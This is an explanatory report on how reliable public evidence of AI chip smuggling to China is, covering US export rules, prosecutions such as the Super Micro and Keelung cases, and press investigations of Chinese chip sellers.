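# How reliable public reports of AI chip diversion are, and what they can support in export controls

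## What chip diversion is and what a report of it must show

AI chip diversion means moving an export-controlled AI chip from its declared buyer or place of use to one for which the seller would have needed a US government licence. The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022, but journalists, prosecutors and researchers have reported for several years that the chips still get there. Most of these chips come from Nvidia, whose chief executive, Jensen Huang, said in May 2025 that there was no evidence of any AI chip diversion. On 3 December 2026 he told the Senate Banking Committee that "computers are being smuggled with our chips in it" (Mollman, 2026, *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*).

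Hardly anyone now disputes that some AI chips are smuggled, but people disagree about how many, who ends up with them, and which transfers broke the law. Public reports answer some of these questions better than others, mainly because nobody tracks a chip all the way from the factory to its user.

### One server's journey

For a server with eight Nvidia chips, Nvidia designs the chips, TSMC makes them in Taiwan, and Nvidia sells them to a server maker such as Super Micro, Dell or Aivres. Nvidia knows what it sold and to whom. It may also know who the server maker's customer is, since large customers often talk to Nvidia directly, but it no longer holds the chips and does not invoice for the finished server. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told senators that he could not answer for which companies his customers sold to, according to McGuire's analysis for the Council on Foreign Relations,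 *After Jensen Huang's Testimony, Can Washington Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* He blamed a "very complicated" supply chain, according to The Straits Times' *Nvidia chief Jensen Huang acknowledges chip smuggling in bruising Senate grilling* (2026).

The server maker adds processors, memory and networking to the AI chips and ships a machine with a serial number. It knows the buyer and the delivery address, but not where the machine goes after someone there signs for it. A distributor may also buy servers in bulk and resell them to smaller firms. It relies mostly on the buyer for information about the end user, the organisation that will operate the chips. Only the declared end user therefore knows where the server is going, and it has a strong reason to lie if it is a front company, buying in its own name for a hidden customer.

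Suppose the server does go into a data centre in Malaysia, as declared. The building's owner may rent out only floor space and power, and has little reason to ask who owns the racks. The cloud company that runs the server knows who pays for the computing time, but may not know who owns that customer. Nobody further up the supply chain can see who logs in.

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which writes and enforces export controls within the US Commerce Department, did not have much more information. Before November 2026, a seller needed no licence to ship to an ordinary Singaporean or Malaysian company, so it did not have to file an application describing the end user. In June 2025, the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, proposed in *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* that BIS at least require companies to notify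 it of each export, re-export and change of owner.

CNAS modelled two ways for smugglers to get chips out of this chain. Shell companies can buy small lots from resellers in third countries and re-export them. Or smugglers can set up a working cloud company abroad, order large volumes directly from a server builder or chip maker, and send on part of what arrives. The second method is much harder to detect because the company has real servers running in a building, and a visitor would have to count them against the purchase records to notice that some were missing.

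Congress is now examining a chain of sales in which Nvidia sold chips to Aivres, which sold them to Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore. Aivres is the American affiliate of Inspur, a Chinese server maker on the Entity List, the US list of foreign organisations that may not receive controlled goods without a licence. McGuire points out that neither sale needed a licence, because the rules do not stop anyone selling chips to a Chinese firm inside the United States, and Megaspeed was formally a Singaporean company. The allegation that Megaspeed then sent chips on to China was still under investigation in December 2026.

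### Which chips China could lawfully buy

Until the second half of 2022, most Chinese companies could buy any data-centre chip that Nvidia made. On 7 October 2022, BIS began to require a licence for chips above certain performance limits, so Chinese companies could no longer lawfully buy the A100 or the newer H100 without one. Nvidia responded with the A800 and H800, which stayed within the limits because they had slower links between chips. Chinese companies could buy them for about a year.

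On 17 October 2023 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) released further rules that also covered the A800 and H800. The rules were meant to reinforce the 2022 controls, according to the BIS release *Commerce Releases Clarifications of Export Control Rules*. The chip rule took effect on 16 November 2023, according to the National Law Review, and kept the licence requirement for all of China. It also extended that requirement, and McGuire describes the rule as blocking sales to companies headquartered in China, wherever in the world they bought.

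Nvidia's next chip for the Chinese market was the H20, which had much less computing power. *Diversion and resale* (2026), by the research group Epoch AI, reports that China imported almost $18 billion worth of H20s between the chip's introduction in 2024 and April 2025, when the Commerce Department began requiring a licence for it. The administration reversed course three months later, as Becher recounts in *Trump Lifted the AI Chip Ban on China*. Beijing then restricted imports of the H20, so the chip remained hard to get even though it was legal to sell again.

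The H200, an improved H100, could not be sold to China until 2026. President Trump said after a summit with Xi Jinping in 2025 that he would allow sales to approved customers, and in January 2026 the US government began to consider applications case by case. It approved ten Chinese buyers, including Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance, and put a 25 per cent tariff on chips that enter the United States on their way to China, according to the Reuters report *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (AsiaOne, 2026). Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told Congress on 14 July that there had been "minimal exports" (*US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips*, AsiaOne, 2026). The first deliveries under China's own import licences had arrived by 21 August, according to *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026).

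Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips of the H200's generation to China in the quarter that ended on 25 October. Colette Kress, the interim chief executive, announced a halt to these sales on 17 November without giving a reason. Jensen Huang had resigned as chief executive the week before. He was back in the post when he testified (Mollman and Feldman, 2026, *Jensen Huang hearing*). On 5 December 2026, American policy still allowed licences for the H200, though Nvidia had no plans to ship any, and still barred sales of Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips, such as the B200, to Chinese buyers. McGuire expects Congress to pass a bill by the end of the year that would write the Blackwell restriction into law for at least 18 months.

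### Smuggling, remote access and lawful purchase

A Chinese company can end up using an Nvidia chip in several ways, some of which are legal. Smuggling means that the chip physically enters a country it may not go to. The law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that American export law treats Hong Kong as part of China. An unlicensed server in a Hong Kong warehouse is therefore already in China under that law. Diversion is a broader term that also covers cases where the chip never enters China, such as when a Singaporean front company buys a server for a hidden Chinese owner and runs it in Malaysia.

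With remote access, a developer uses chips that stay abroad. A developer in Beijing, for example, can rent time on a server in Malaysia over the internet. As late as April 2026, Epoch AI described this as generally permitted, subject to sanctions lists and some restrictions on end use, and its estimate of smuggling excludes it. The law changed on 19 November 2026, when the rule in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) took effect. Sellers now need a licence for advanced chips if they know the chips will go into a data centre that supplies a "significant" volume of computing to companies headquartered in China.

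Morrison Foerster puts the threshold at 12 million units of total processing performance, which multiplies a chip's operations per second by the bit length of the numbers it handles. An H100 scores about 15,800, so the threshold is roughly 760 H100s. Systems that recommend products or videos are exempt. Data centres that already serve Chinese customers above the threshold have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence.

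The legality of the older rentals is disputed. In the House Select Committee on the CCP's *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (2026), the committee's chairman, John Moolenaar, welcomed the rule for closing loopholes that China had been "exploiting for years". Calling something a loophole normally implies that it was legal. But BIS also used the rule to make assertions about the legal status of past remote-access arrangements, and Morrison Foerster calls those assertions "significant but contestable".

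Politicians tend to group these activities together. Senator Tim Scott opened the December hearing by naming "chip smuggling, third country intermediaries, and remote access workarounds" as ways to "evade or outright violate" the controls (Hendrix, 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*). A proven case of remote access does not add to the count of smuggled chips, so this grouping is a poor guide to evidence, though it may be fair as a list of worries.

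Lawful purchases also make diversion harder to establish. An H800 in a Chinese data centre may have been sold in the summer of 2023, when no licence was needed, and an H20 may have been sold lawfully in 2024. A photograph of an H200 in Shanghai would have been good evidence of smuggling in September 2025, but one taken in October 2026 could show one of the roughly 10,000 that several large internet companies had each obtained by then, according to a Reuters account carried by AsiaOne. James reports that, under Beijing's import limits, most of each company's American allowance, apparently up to 100,000 chips, must stay outside the mainland. A chip imported beyond those limits might therefore break a Chinese rule but no American one.

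### Five things to establish

A report that proved a case of smuggling in full would have to establish all of the following.

1. The chips left the declared buyer. Shipping records can show this, or a count at the buyer's site that comes up short. A short count can also have a dull explanation, such as servers still in a warehouse or a lawful resale that nobody wrote down.

2. They reached China. This is a separate fact, and the gap can be very large. US prosecutors allege that people at Super Micro steered $2.5 billion worth of servers to a front company that was sending them on to China. Epoch AI notes that the indictment puts only $510 million worth explicitly in China, although other passages suggest that prosecutors believe at least half of the total got there.

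3. Somebody identifiable uses them. It matters a good deal for policy whether the user is a weapons laboratory, a leading AI developer or an online shop. Evidence from the Chinese grey market is especially thin here, because it comes from sellers and brokers, who may not know or may not say where the machines go next.

4. The transfer broke a rule in force on the day. The dates above decide many cases, but not all of them. In January 2025 the Biden administration published the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing scheme. BIS announced that May that it would not enforce the rule, and formally rescinded it only in November 2026, so for a year and a half a shipment could conflict with a published regulation that the government had disowned. Ownership can decide the matter too. If Megaspeed was really a Chinese company, sales to it needed a licence even if every chip stayed in Malaysia. And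 the breach usually lies upstream of the scene that a reporter can observe, since, as Epoch AI point out, selling export-controlled chips is not illegal within China.

5. How many chips there were. A report may give the number in chips, servers, dollars or computing capacity, and these do not convert neatly.

Analysts usually measure capacity in H100-equivalents (H100e), which lets them add up different chip models. One H100e is the computing capacity of one Nvidia H100, which Epoch AI measures in 8-bit operations per second. In Epoch's table, 400 A100s come to only 126 H100e, while the roughly 80,000 chips of the Super Micro case, about half of them B200s, come to 141,000. A headline chip count can therefore overstate or understate computing power by a factor of two or three. H100e does not account for memory, so it underrates a chip like the H20, which is slow at arithmetic but moves data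 quickly.

Dollar figures are a worse measure, because resale prices in China can be one and a half to two times the manufacturer's price. Epoch AI records one order of about 2,000 chips as $50 million at the manufacturer's price and $103 million at the resale price. Even lawful trade is hard to count. In early November 2026, Reuters reported that about 600,000 H200s were in Hong Kong awaiting Beijing's permission to enter the mainland. At $25,000 each, the price Epoch's table implies for an H100, they would be worth $15 billion, but Nvidia said it had sold only $2.4 billion under licence in the quarter just ended. Exports before mid-July had been minimal, so earlier sales do not explain the difference. Nvidia may not yet have booked most of those chips as sales, or the Hong Kong number may be wrong.

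Very few reports cover all five points, and which ones a report covers depends mostly on which part of the supply chain its author could observe. CNAS searched three Chinese online marketplaces and found 132 listings for controlled chips, many with photographs. The listings are some evidence that chips reached China, but they don't show which buyer the chips had left or who would use them, and CNAS itself calls the stock figures patchy and probably unreliable. A story about a Chinese developer renting servers in Malaysia may name the user and even give the number of chips, even though no chips have left the declared buyer. In the Megaspeed case, investigators have purchase records, a named company and its former executive, and two days of questioning the head of Nvidia under oath, but McGuire still considers the number of chips that went to China unknown.

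## Criminal cases

Criminal cases contain the most detailed public evidence of chip diversion. Investigators with a warrant can read suspects' messages and demand bank records and sales files that reporters would not see. But most chip cases make the news on the day prosecutors announce the charges, before any court has tested the evidence. A case's value as evidence depends on how far it has progressed and exactly what the defendants are accused of.

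### From complaint to verdict

A federal case in the United States often starts with a complaint. An investigator swears to a statement of facts, and a magistrate judge can authorize an arrest if it shows probable cause, meaning reasonable grounds to believe that the suspect committed a crime. The Justice Department (2025) filed a complaint on 28 November 2025 against Benlin Yuan, the Canadian chief executive of an IT company in Virginia. It consists of a form listing the laws that Yuan allegedly broke and an affidavit by a Commerce Department special agent. Yuan could not answer the complaint at that point because the court kept the file sealed.

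Prosecutors normally need an indictment to take a serious charge to trial. A grand jury of 16 to 23 citizens hears the prosecution's evidence in private, and at least 12 of them must find probable cause. The standard is the same as for a complaint and the defence again takes no part, so an indictment is only slightly better evidence that the allegations are true. Indictments tend to be more informative than complaints, because prosecutors have had longer to investigate and expect to have to prove the charges.

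A guilty plea is much stronger evidence. The defendant admits the crime in open court, and the judge has to check that the plea has a factual basis. Defendants can still have reasons to accept the prosecutors' version of events. Alan Hao Hsu, a Texas businessman who pleaded guilty to smuggling Nvidia chips in 2025, agreed to cooperate and could get a shorter sentence for it, according to Covering Katy News' *Fort Bend Man Pleads Guilty to Smuggling AI Chips to China*.

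At a trial, the defence can question the witnesses, and the jurors must all agree that the prosecution has proved its case beyond reasonable doubt. The convictions below all rest on pleas, so no jury has weighed the evidence behind them.

Even a conviction at trial may not establish what matters for policy, which is whether chips reached China and how many. Prosecutors in these cases often charge conspiracy, which is an agreement to commit a crime, and they can prove a conspiracy to export chips without proving that any arrived. The jury has to decide whether the defendants made the agreement, but usually not how many servers they moved.

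### The Super Micro indictment

On 19 March 2026 prosecutors in Manhattan unsealed an indictment against three people connected with Super Micro. Yih-Shyan "Wally" Liaw had co-founded the company and sat on its board. Ruei-Tsang "Steven" Chang was a general manager in its Taiwan office, and Ting-Wei "Willy" Sun was an outside broker whom prosecutors call a "fixer". The indictment charged each man with three counts of conspiracy: to violate the export control law, to smuggle goods out of the United States, and to defraud the government.

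The Justice Department's *Three Charged With Conspiring To Unlawfully Divert U.S. Artificial Intelligence Technology* describes the scheme alleged by New York prosecutors. Liaw and Chang allegedly told executives of a Southeast Asian firm, which prosecutors call Company-1, to order servers as if for its own use. Super Micro assembled many of the servers in the United States, shipped them to its facilities in Taiwan and delivered them to Company-1 elsewhere in the region. A logistics company then repacked them in unmarked boxes and sent them to China, although nobody had a licence to export them there.

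Super Micro's compliance staff put holds on shipments and started audits as Company-1's orders grew, according to Nonpro Archive's *How prosecutors allege Supermicro-linked employees and associates diverted AI servers to China*, which summarises the indictment. Liaw and Chang allegedly worked to get the holds lifted. Chang also allegedly arranged a "friendly" auditor and helped to produce false leases, so that Company-1 would appear to have enough data-centre space for everything it was buying. When Super Micro audited the firm in August 2025, the defendants allegedly filled its storage sites with non-working dummy servers. They allegedly reused some of them for a Commerce Department check that December.

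The evidence prosecutors describe is mainly messages, documents and camera footage. The messages, sent on encrypted apps, are about how many servers Company-1 should order, where in China to ship them and how to hide the scheme. If prosecutors have read them correctly, the messages are good evidence of what the defendants intended and where the servers were supposed to go, but weaker evidence that any particular server got there, since a planned shipment can fail.

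Company-1 had to appear to be the end user before Super Micro would approve the sales, so a forged lease or end-user statement shows that someone deceived the seller. Investigators can also check such documents independently, for instance by asking the landlord how much space the firm rented.

Prosecutors published stills from a warehouse's surveillance cameras that they say show Sun and another broker preparing the replicas for the Commerce Department's inspectors. The two allegedly used a hair dryer to remove labels and serial-number stickers and attach them to the replicas. It is hard to think of an innocent reason for doing this. But a replica in a warehouse only shows that the real server is probably missing, and prosecutors need the messages or shipping records to show that it went to China.

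If the evidence is as prosecutors describe it, they have a strong case that servers left the declared buyer and that nobody had the necessary licence. They also have a fairly strong case that many of the servers reached China. They did not name the Chinese customers in the March announcement, so the public could not tell whether the chips went to a military laboratory or an internet company.

### How $510 million became $2.5 billion

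Prosecutors said in March that Company-1 bought about $2.5 billion worth of servers from Super Micro in 2024 and 2025. They alleged that the defendants diverted at least $510 million worth to China between late April and mid-May 2025. Only the $510 million, about a fifth of the total purchases, is a specific claim about servers that reached China.

The true amount could well be higher than $510 million, which covers roughly three weeks and only servers assembled in the United States. Prosecutors also allege that the defendants set out "thousands" of dummy servers. If Epoch AI's count of about 80,000 chips covers the whole $2.5 billion, it implies 10,000 eight-chip servers at $250,000 each. Two thousand missing servers would then be worth $500 million, and several thousand would be worth a good deal more. This check is rough because prosecutors do not say that every dummy replaced a missing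 server, and Company-1 may have kept and run some real ones. Epoch AI infers from the document that prosecutors believe at least half of the total reached China, which seems plausible, but prosecutors have not stated that figure themselves.

Many press reports gave the larger number, $2.5 billion, as the amount smuggled, though their wording varied. *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers* (Freifeld, 2026), a Reuters report, said the three stood accused of "conspiring to divert about $2.5 billion worth" of technology. That is defensible, since prosecutors allege that the defendants set up the purchases to divert the servers. Scannell's March report for CNN listed the conspiracy charges in its second paragraph, but its opening sentence said prosecutors had charged the three with "diverting $2.5 billion worth of servers". A reader who stopped there would naturally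 think that servers worth that much had arrived in China. Bloomberg Government's *Super Micro Co-Founder Charged With Smuggling, Departs Board* (2026) was vaguer, saying Liaw faced charges of "illegally diverting billions of dollars" in servers.

The New York prosecutors' announcement gave the journalists some encouragement. Its subheading included the phrase "Billions of Dollars' Worth of Servers", and it quoted a senior FBI official as saying that the defendants had conspired to sell billions of dollars' worth to buyers in China. The $510 million figure first appears more than halfway down the text.

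The government's wording was also inconsistent. Justice Department headquarters in Washington published a second version of the announcement, *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence*, in which the head of the FBI's New York office accuses the defendants of diverting "hundreds of servers". In the New York version, the same official accuses them of conspiring to divert "significant quantities". If there were fewer than a thousand servers, they would have to cost more than half a million dollars each on average to total $510 million, about twice the average implied by Epoch AI's count. The New York page was updated later than the Washington one, so someone may have corrected the quotation, but neither page explains the difference.

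A careful summary of the March indictment is hardly longer than the inaccurate ones: prosecutors allege that the defendants steered $2.5 billion worth of servers to a pass-through company and diverted at least $510 million worth of them to China.

### What Sun's plea adds

Liaw and Sun both pleaded not guilty in April 2026. Sun signed a plea agreement in September, according to Farrell's *DOJ links Megaspeed to multibillion-dollar Nvidia-chip smuggling scheme* (2026), and pleaded guilty in a Manhattan court on 8 October. *Contractor pleads guilty to diverting Nvidia chips from US to China* (China Economic Review, 2026) reports that he admitted to four counts. Three match the conspiracy charges from March, and the fourth is conspiracy to obstruct justice. The obstruction count may relate to the dummy servers that Sun allegedly prepared for Commerce Department inspectors, but the press reports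 of the plea do not say which acts it covers.

The plea strengthens the central allegation. Until October, the public had only the prosecutors' word that a scheme existed, and the prosecutors might have misread some odd messages between salespeople. Now one of the people accused of running the scheme has admitted to conspiring to break the export rules, which he would be unlikely to do if the servers had stayed with Company-1.

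It adds much less on the amount. None of the press accounts gives a number of servers or a dollar value that Sun personally admitted to, and several repeat the $2.5 billion as background. The accounts also differ on when the alleged scheme began. Freifeld put the start at around 2024, while the China Economic Review item, summarising Reuters three days later, gave October 2023. The H100 had needed a licence since 2022, so the earlier date does not change whether one was required, but it could bring more purchases into the scheme.

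American courts also do not let a jury treat Sun's guilty plea as proof of anyone else's guilt. To use what Sun knows against Liaw, prosecutors would normally have to call Sun as a witness, and Liaw's lawyers could then question him about what he stood to gain from his deal. Constantin (2026), in *Super Micro case ‘fixer’ pleads guilty to sending AI servers to China*, reports that Sun will be sentenced in September 2027. Courts often wait to sentence cooperating defendants until they have testified, but the reports of Sun's deal with prosecutors do not say that he agreed to cooperate.

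On 8 December, prosecutors unsealed a superseding indictment that added a defendant and tied the scheme to Megaspeed. Liaw maintains his innocence and was awaiting trial when AFP's *US indicts three on smuggling Nvidia chips to China* (2026) appeared that day. Chang had not appeared in court by October. Super Micro is not a defendant. Its chief executive, Charles Liang, said in March that the men had deceived the company too, and Super Micro said in August that its current senior leaders had not known of the scheme.

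### Other prosecutions

The table lists the other main cases. The last column gives a charge or plea with its date, and cases that began in 2025 may have had later developments. Everything except the guilty pleas is an allegation.

| Case | Chips | Amount | Route | Charge or plea |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Singapore, three men | Servers that may have held Nvidia chips | About $390 million in transactions | Singapore to Malaysia; final destination unclear | Fraud charges, February 2025 |
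| ALX Solutions, California | H100 and others | Tens of millions of dollars | Freight forwarders in Singapore and Malaysia | Complaint against two people, August 2025 |
| Hao Global, Texas (Operation Gatekeeper) | H100, H200 | At least $160 million, including attempted exports | Shell company with funding from China | Guilty pleas, 10 October 2025; sentencing of Hsu set for 18 February 2026 |
| Janford Realtor, Florida | A100, H100, H200 | 400 A100s exported; later shipments stopped | Malaysia and Thailand | Indictment of four people, November 2025 |
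| Yuan and Gong (Operation Gatekeeper) | Nvidia chips | No separate total | Alleged contacts at a Hong Kong logistics company | Complaints, 28 November and 2 December 2025 |
| Zheng, Kelly and English | AI servers | No total for chips delivered | Thailand | Charges against three people, March 2026 |
| Keelung, Taiwan | B300 | 74 servers delivered, 56 stopped | Direct, or through Indonesia, Japan and Hong Kong | Indictments, 24 August 2026 |
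| Greg Lui, California | AI servers | $300 million | United States to China | Charges, around the start of October 2026 |

Adding up the amounts would be a mistake, because they can include attempted exports. For Hao Global, the Justice Department's *U.S. Authorities Shut Down Major China-Linked AI Tech Smuggling Network* reports that Hsu and others "exported and attempted to export" at least $160 million worth of chips. An unknown part of that never left the country. Arnold & Porter's summary, *DOJ Shutdown of Major China-Linked AI Tech Smuggling Network* (2025), leaves out the attempts, presumably for brevity, and reports that Hsu and his company pleaded guilty to smuggling chips worth at least $160 million.

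Prosecutors in Singapore accuse the three men of lying to server suppliers about who would use the equipment. Singapore's law minister said in March 2025 that the servers had gone on to Malaysia, and that the authorities did not know for certain whether they had stayed there. The case could therefore end in convictions without showing that any chips reached China. The Singapore figure belongs on a list of suspected diversion, but not in a count of chips smuggled into China.

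The number of chips matters as well as the number of cases. By Epoch AI's figures, the 400 A100s in the Janford Realtor case had less than a thousandth of the computing capacity of the chips in the Super Micro case, but a count of prosecutions gives the two cases equal weight.

Money transfers often provide the link to China in the smaller cases. ALX Solutions shipped to freight forwarders in Singapore and Malaysia, but according to investigators its payments came from companies in Hong Kong and mainland China. Nicholas Ganjei, the US attorney for southern Texas, said in a news conference covered by the public broadcaster KEDT (2025) that Hao Global had "virtually no assets or resources" and that Hsu had paid for the scheme with more than $50 million in transfers from companies and people that investigators traced back to China. These transfers are useful evidence because payments of that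 size are harder for a front company to fake than an end user. But a payment from China does not by itself show where the chips ended up, since the payer could have been buying servers to run in Malaysia.

Charges can differ even within one investigation. Prosecutors accused Yuan of conspiring to violate the export control law. In a complaint filed four days later, the Justice Department (2025) accused Fanyue "Tom" Gong, a Chinese national who owned a technology company in New York, of conspiracy and smuggling. Both complaints are allegations, not findings of guilt, and Hsu's plea does not change that, even though the same announcement brought all three men to public attention.

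### Counting defendants in Keelung

On 24 August 2026, prosecutors in Keelung, Taiwan, announced charges over the export of Super Micro servers containing Nvidia's B300 chips. An Associated Press story published by ABC News, *Taiwan charges 9 over AI server exports to China* (2026), reported that nine people faced charges, including one from Nvidia and two from Super Micro. Focus Taiwan, the English version of Taiwan's Central News Agency, gave the number as eight in its headline, *8 indicted over illegal Nvidia server exports to China* (2026). Two days later, China Economic Review's *Secret supply chains* (2026) described the defendants as "a group of nine Nvidia employees".

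According to the prosecutors' statement, as reported by Taipei Times (2026), eight people were charged with breach of trust and document forgery over the server exports, and a ninth was charged in a related case about money allegedly siphoned from a distributor. The Associated Press and the Central News Agency were therefore both right, and differed only in whether they counted the related case.

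One of the eight worked for Nvidia's Taiwan office and two worked for Super Micro's. Focus Taiwan lists the other five as the chief executive of a distributor, a project manager at a data-centre company, the head of a customs broker, the head of a trading company and the president of a server seller. The ninth defendant ran an electronics company and allegedly issued false invoices. The person in charge of the server seller was still at large, and prosecutors had not indicted him.

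Overlapping charges can also lead a careless reader to overcount the defendants. The Korea Times' *Nvidia worker among 9 charged in Taiwan chip smuggling case* (2026) reports that eight people were charged with breach of trust and forgery and three with embezzlement. Focus Taiwan names the three as Ho (the electronics executive), Lin (from Super Micro) and Lu (from the distributor). Lin and Lu are also among the eight, so the total is nine, not eleven.

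*Secret supply chains* contains other mistakes. It attributes the charges to a court, but prosecutors had brought them and no court had ruled. It calls them the first charges against individuals for violating the export controls, although Hsu's guilty plea had been public for more than eight months. It also describes the Nvidia defendant as "a member of senior management". This probably comes from his job title, which translates as "senior partner manager" at the Taiwan branch in the Central News Agency's Chinese story (王, 2026, *搭載輝達晶片伺服器銷中獲利逾6億 台灣分公司經理等8人起訴*). That job is far below Nvidia's senior management, and the mistake matters because the magazine went on to treat his seniority as a serious concern for the company.

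Other outlets confused servers with chips. Prosecutors said the defendants had ordered 130 servers, of which 74 reached Chinese customers and customs officials stopped 56. MT Newswires' *Taiwan Charges Nine People, Including Ex-Nvidia Employee, of Smuggling AI Servers* reported that 130 "graphics processing units" were released to Chinese customers. If each server held the usual eight chips, the 74 that arrived contained 592. The MT Newswires figure was therefore less than a quarter of the likely number of chips, even though it included the 56 servers that never left Taiwan. The Associated Press made a milder version of the same error when it described the servers as graphics processing units known as "B300".

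The charges are also weaker evidence of export-control violations than the headlines suggest. The defendants are accused of breach of trust, for betraying companies whose interests they were supposed to serve, and of forgery, for the false papers. Prosecutors said the defendants knew that Nvidia and Super Micro had "rigorous internal control procedures" and colluded to get around them. Nvidia required buyers to be on an approved list, and staff had to inspect the site for any order of more than eight servers. The Nvidia manager allegedly told his employer that this verification had taken place when the site lacked the power and bandwidth for 130 servers. A conviction would be good evidence of that deception, but a Taiwanese court can convict someone of forgery without deciding whether the shipments broke American rules.

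Correcting these errors required no secret information. The prosecutors' statement that day gave the number of defendants, their employers and the number of servers. Anyone citing a criminal case can avoid most of the mistakes introduced in retelling by spending a few minutes reading the charging document or the prosecutors' announcement. These may still contain the prosecutors' own mistakes, as the two versions of the Super Micro announcement show.

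### Which schemes reach a court

Criminal cases include only the schemes that investigators caught, which are probably not representative of all diversion. American prosecutors are most likely to bring a case when someone bought the chips in the United States, the chips passed through an American company, or a suspect can be arrested there. Two Chinese companies dealing with a reseller in a third country leave fewer records that an American court can obtain. Even a detailed indictment may not bring a suspect to court, as in Chang's case.

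Cooperation by companies also affects which cases are in the sample. Super Micro said its help to the Taiwanese authorities had led to the arrest of two of its former employees. A server maker that keeps good records and hands them over can appear in more cases than one that does neither, so ranking companies by the number of prosecutions that mention their products could be misleading.

Criminal cases also become public months or years after the alleged conduct. Prosecutors date the alleged conspiracy involving Yuan from November 2023, two years before they filed the complaint. Super Micro servers worth $510 million allegedly went to China over three weeks, ten months before the indictment. In the Keelung case, the defendants allegedly planned the exports in July 2025. Prosecutors sought to detain three suspects in May 2026, in what Taipei Times' *Prosecutors seek to detain trio over AI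 chip smuggling* (2026) called Taiwan's first crackdown on semiconductor smuggling, and the indictments followed in August.

Sealed files add to the delay. Police arrested Hsu in May 2025 and he pleaded guilty on 10 October, but prosecutors announced the case only on 8 December. Ganjei called it the first conviction in an AI diversion case. Anyone searching public records that November would have found no such convictions, and might have taken this as support for Jensen Huang's statement in May that there was no evidence of diversion.

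The series of criminal cases since late 2025 does not show that smuggling was increasing at the time. Much of the alleged conduct dates from 2023 to mid-2025, and the charges may mostly reflect earlier investigations that took a year or two to finish. Similarly, a year with few new charges would not show that smuggling had stopped.

A prosecution can show that a particular diversion method worked, at least for a while, and a guilty plea or verdict makes that conclusion very hard to dismiss. If prosecutors separate deliveries from orders and attempts, the case can also establish a minimum for the amount diverted. Court files do not cover the shipments that investigators missed, so they cannot show the detection rate, which is the share of all diverted chips that ever appears in a public case or report.

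## Journalists' investigations of chip sellers

Journalists have mostly studied the market inside China, the part of the route that American prosecutors find hardest to reach. Selling controlled chips is legal there, so vendors advertise, quote prices and sometimes let a reporter film the goods. But much of what a reporter hears there comes from people who want to make a sale.

### How reporters get their evidence

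The simplest method is to visit shops and ask vendors whether they can supply the chips. The Japan Times (2023) ran an early example from Huaqiangbei, the electronics district of Shenzhen. The shops in its SEG Plaza tower did not advertise Nvidia's A100 chips, but two vendors said on condition of anonymity that they could supply small numbers at $20,000 each, double the usual price. Such interviews show that a vendor offers the chips and at what price, but not that the vendor has any.

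Reporters can also pose as buyers. A vendor who thinks he has found a customer will probably give a realistic price and delivery time, but he has a strong incentive to exaggerate his stock. If he knows he is talking to a journalist, he has less to gain by exaggerating, but he loses nothing if what he says is wrong.

Documents are better evidence. A sales contract lists the parties, model, price and date, and a reporter can look up the companies in a public register. One contract is easy to forge, but it would take a lot of work to forge dozens from different firms that agree on prices and models. Even a genuine contract only proves that two parties made a deal, so the reporter still needs a payment record, a delivery note or a witness to show that the servers arrived.

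Photographs and serial numbers can also mislead. A seller can copy a picture from someone else's listing. A serial number should let the manufacturer look up the first buyer, but smugglers know this and can copy the number onto another machine. In December 2024 the technology news site The Information reported that some customers had duplicated the serial numbers of their Nvidia servers, according to TweakTown's *US government asks NVIDIA how its AI GPUs have ended up in China*. Finding the right serial number on a server in Malaysia therefore doesn't prove that the original is still there.

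Reporters normally ask the companies for comment before or soon after they publish, and the reply can be more useful than the original tip. In late November 2026 there were reports of a Gigabyte rack of Nvidia's GB300 chips at a site in Shanghai. Gigabyte, a Taiwanese server maker, responded that the rack was a licensed sample it had shipped to Malaysia in late 2025, according to Voltgrid News' *Gigabyte Calls Shanghai GB300 NVL72 Rack a Licensed 2025 Malaysia Sample* (2026). Nobody has confirmed how the rack got from Malaysia to Shanghai. If Gigabyte's explanation is correct, it supplied the original destination, which a reporter looking at a rack in China can almost never learn alone.

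### Two newspapers in the summer of 2024

The Wall Street Journal found more than 70 distributors advertising what they said were restricted Nvidia chips and contacted 25 of them, according to a repost of its July 2024 story (*Underground Network*, 2024). Many of these sellers said they could get dozens of high-end chips a month. According to Semafor's summary, some offered whole eight-chip servers for around $300,000, and the quantities would suit a startup or a small research institution but not a technology giant.

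The Journal traced one delivery in detail. According to Tom's Hardware's *Underground network smuggles Nvidia's AI GPUs into China despite US sanctions*, a 26-year-old Chinese student carried six Nvidia chips in his luggage from Singapore to China in the autumn of 2023. He said he received $100 for each. Epoch AI lists the chips as A100s, which had by then needed a licence for a year, with combined computing power equal to 1.9 H100s. The best-supported part of the story therefore involves very little computing power, and the policy-relevant part relies on vendors' claims about what they could obtain.

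At least one other outlet also misunderstood the fee. TweakTown reported that the student had "declared the value" of the cards at $100 each. That would mean he made a false customs declaration, which the Journal had not reported.

The New York Times published its own investigation that August. Its reporters found nearly 100 shops claiming to sell the chips and interviewed 11 vendors, according to Epoch AI. Several traders said that customers often ordered 200 or 300 chips at a time. The Decoder's *Banned Nvidia AI chips worth over $100 million shipped to China* reports that one trader produced evidence that over 2,000 top Nvidia chips, worth $103 million, had gone from Hong Kong to the mainland that April.

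That is over 300 times as many chips as the student carried, and the trader had some evidence of the deal. The price is also believable, at about $51,500 a chip. That is roughly twice the manufacturer's price for an H100, and vendors in Shenzhen had asked for the same markup on A100s a year earlier. Asia Financial, which took the story from another outlet, changed the 2,000 chips to 2,000 servers. At eight chips per server, the $103 million would have bought 16,000 chips at about $6,400 each, a quarter of their price new.

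The evidence starts in Hong Kong, which American export law treats as part of China, so whoever broke the law probably did so before the journey the trader described. The Times does not identify the company that first bought the chips in its account of that shipment.

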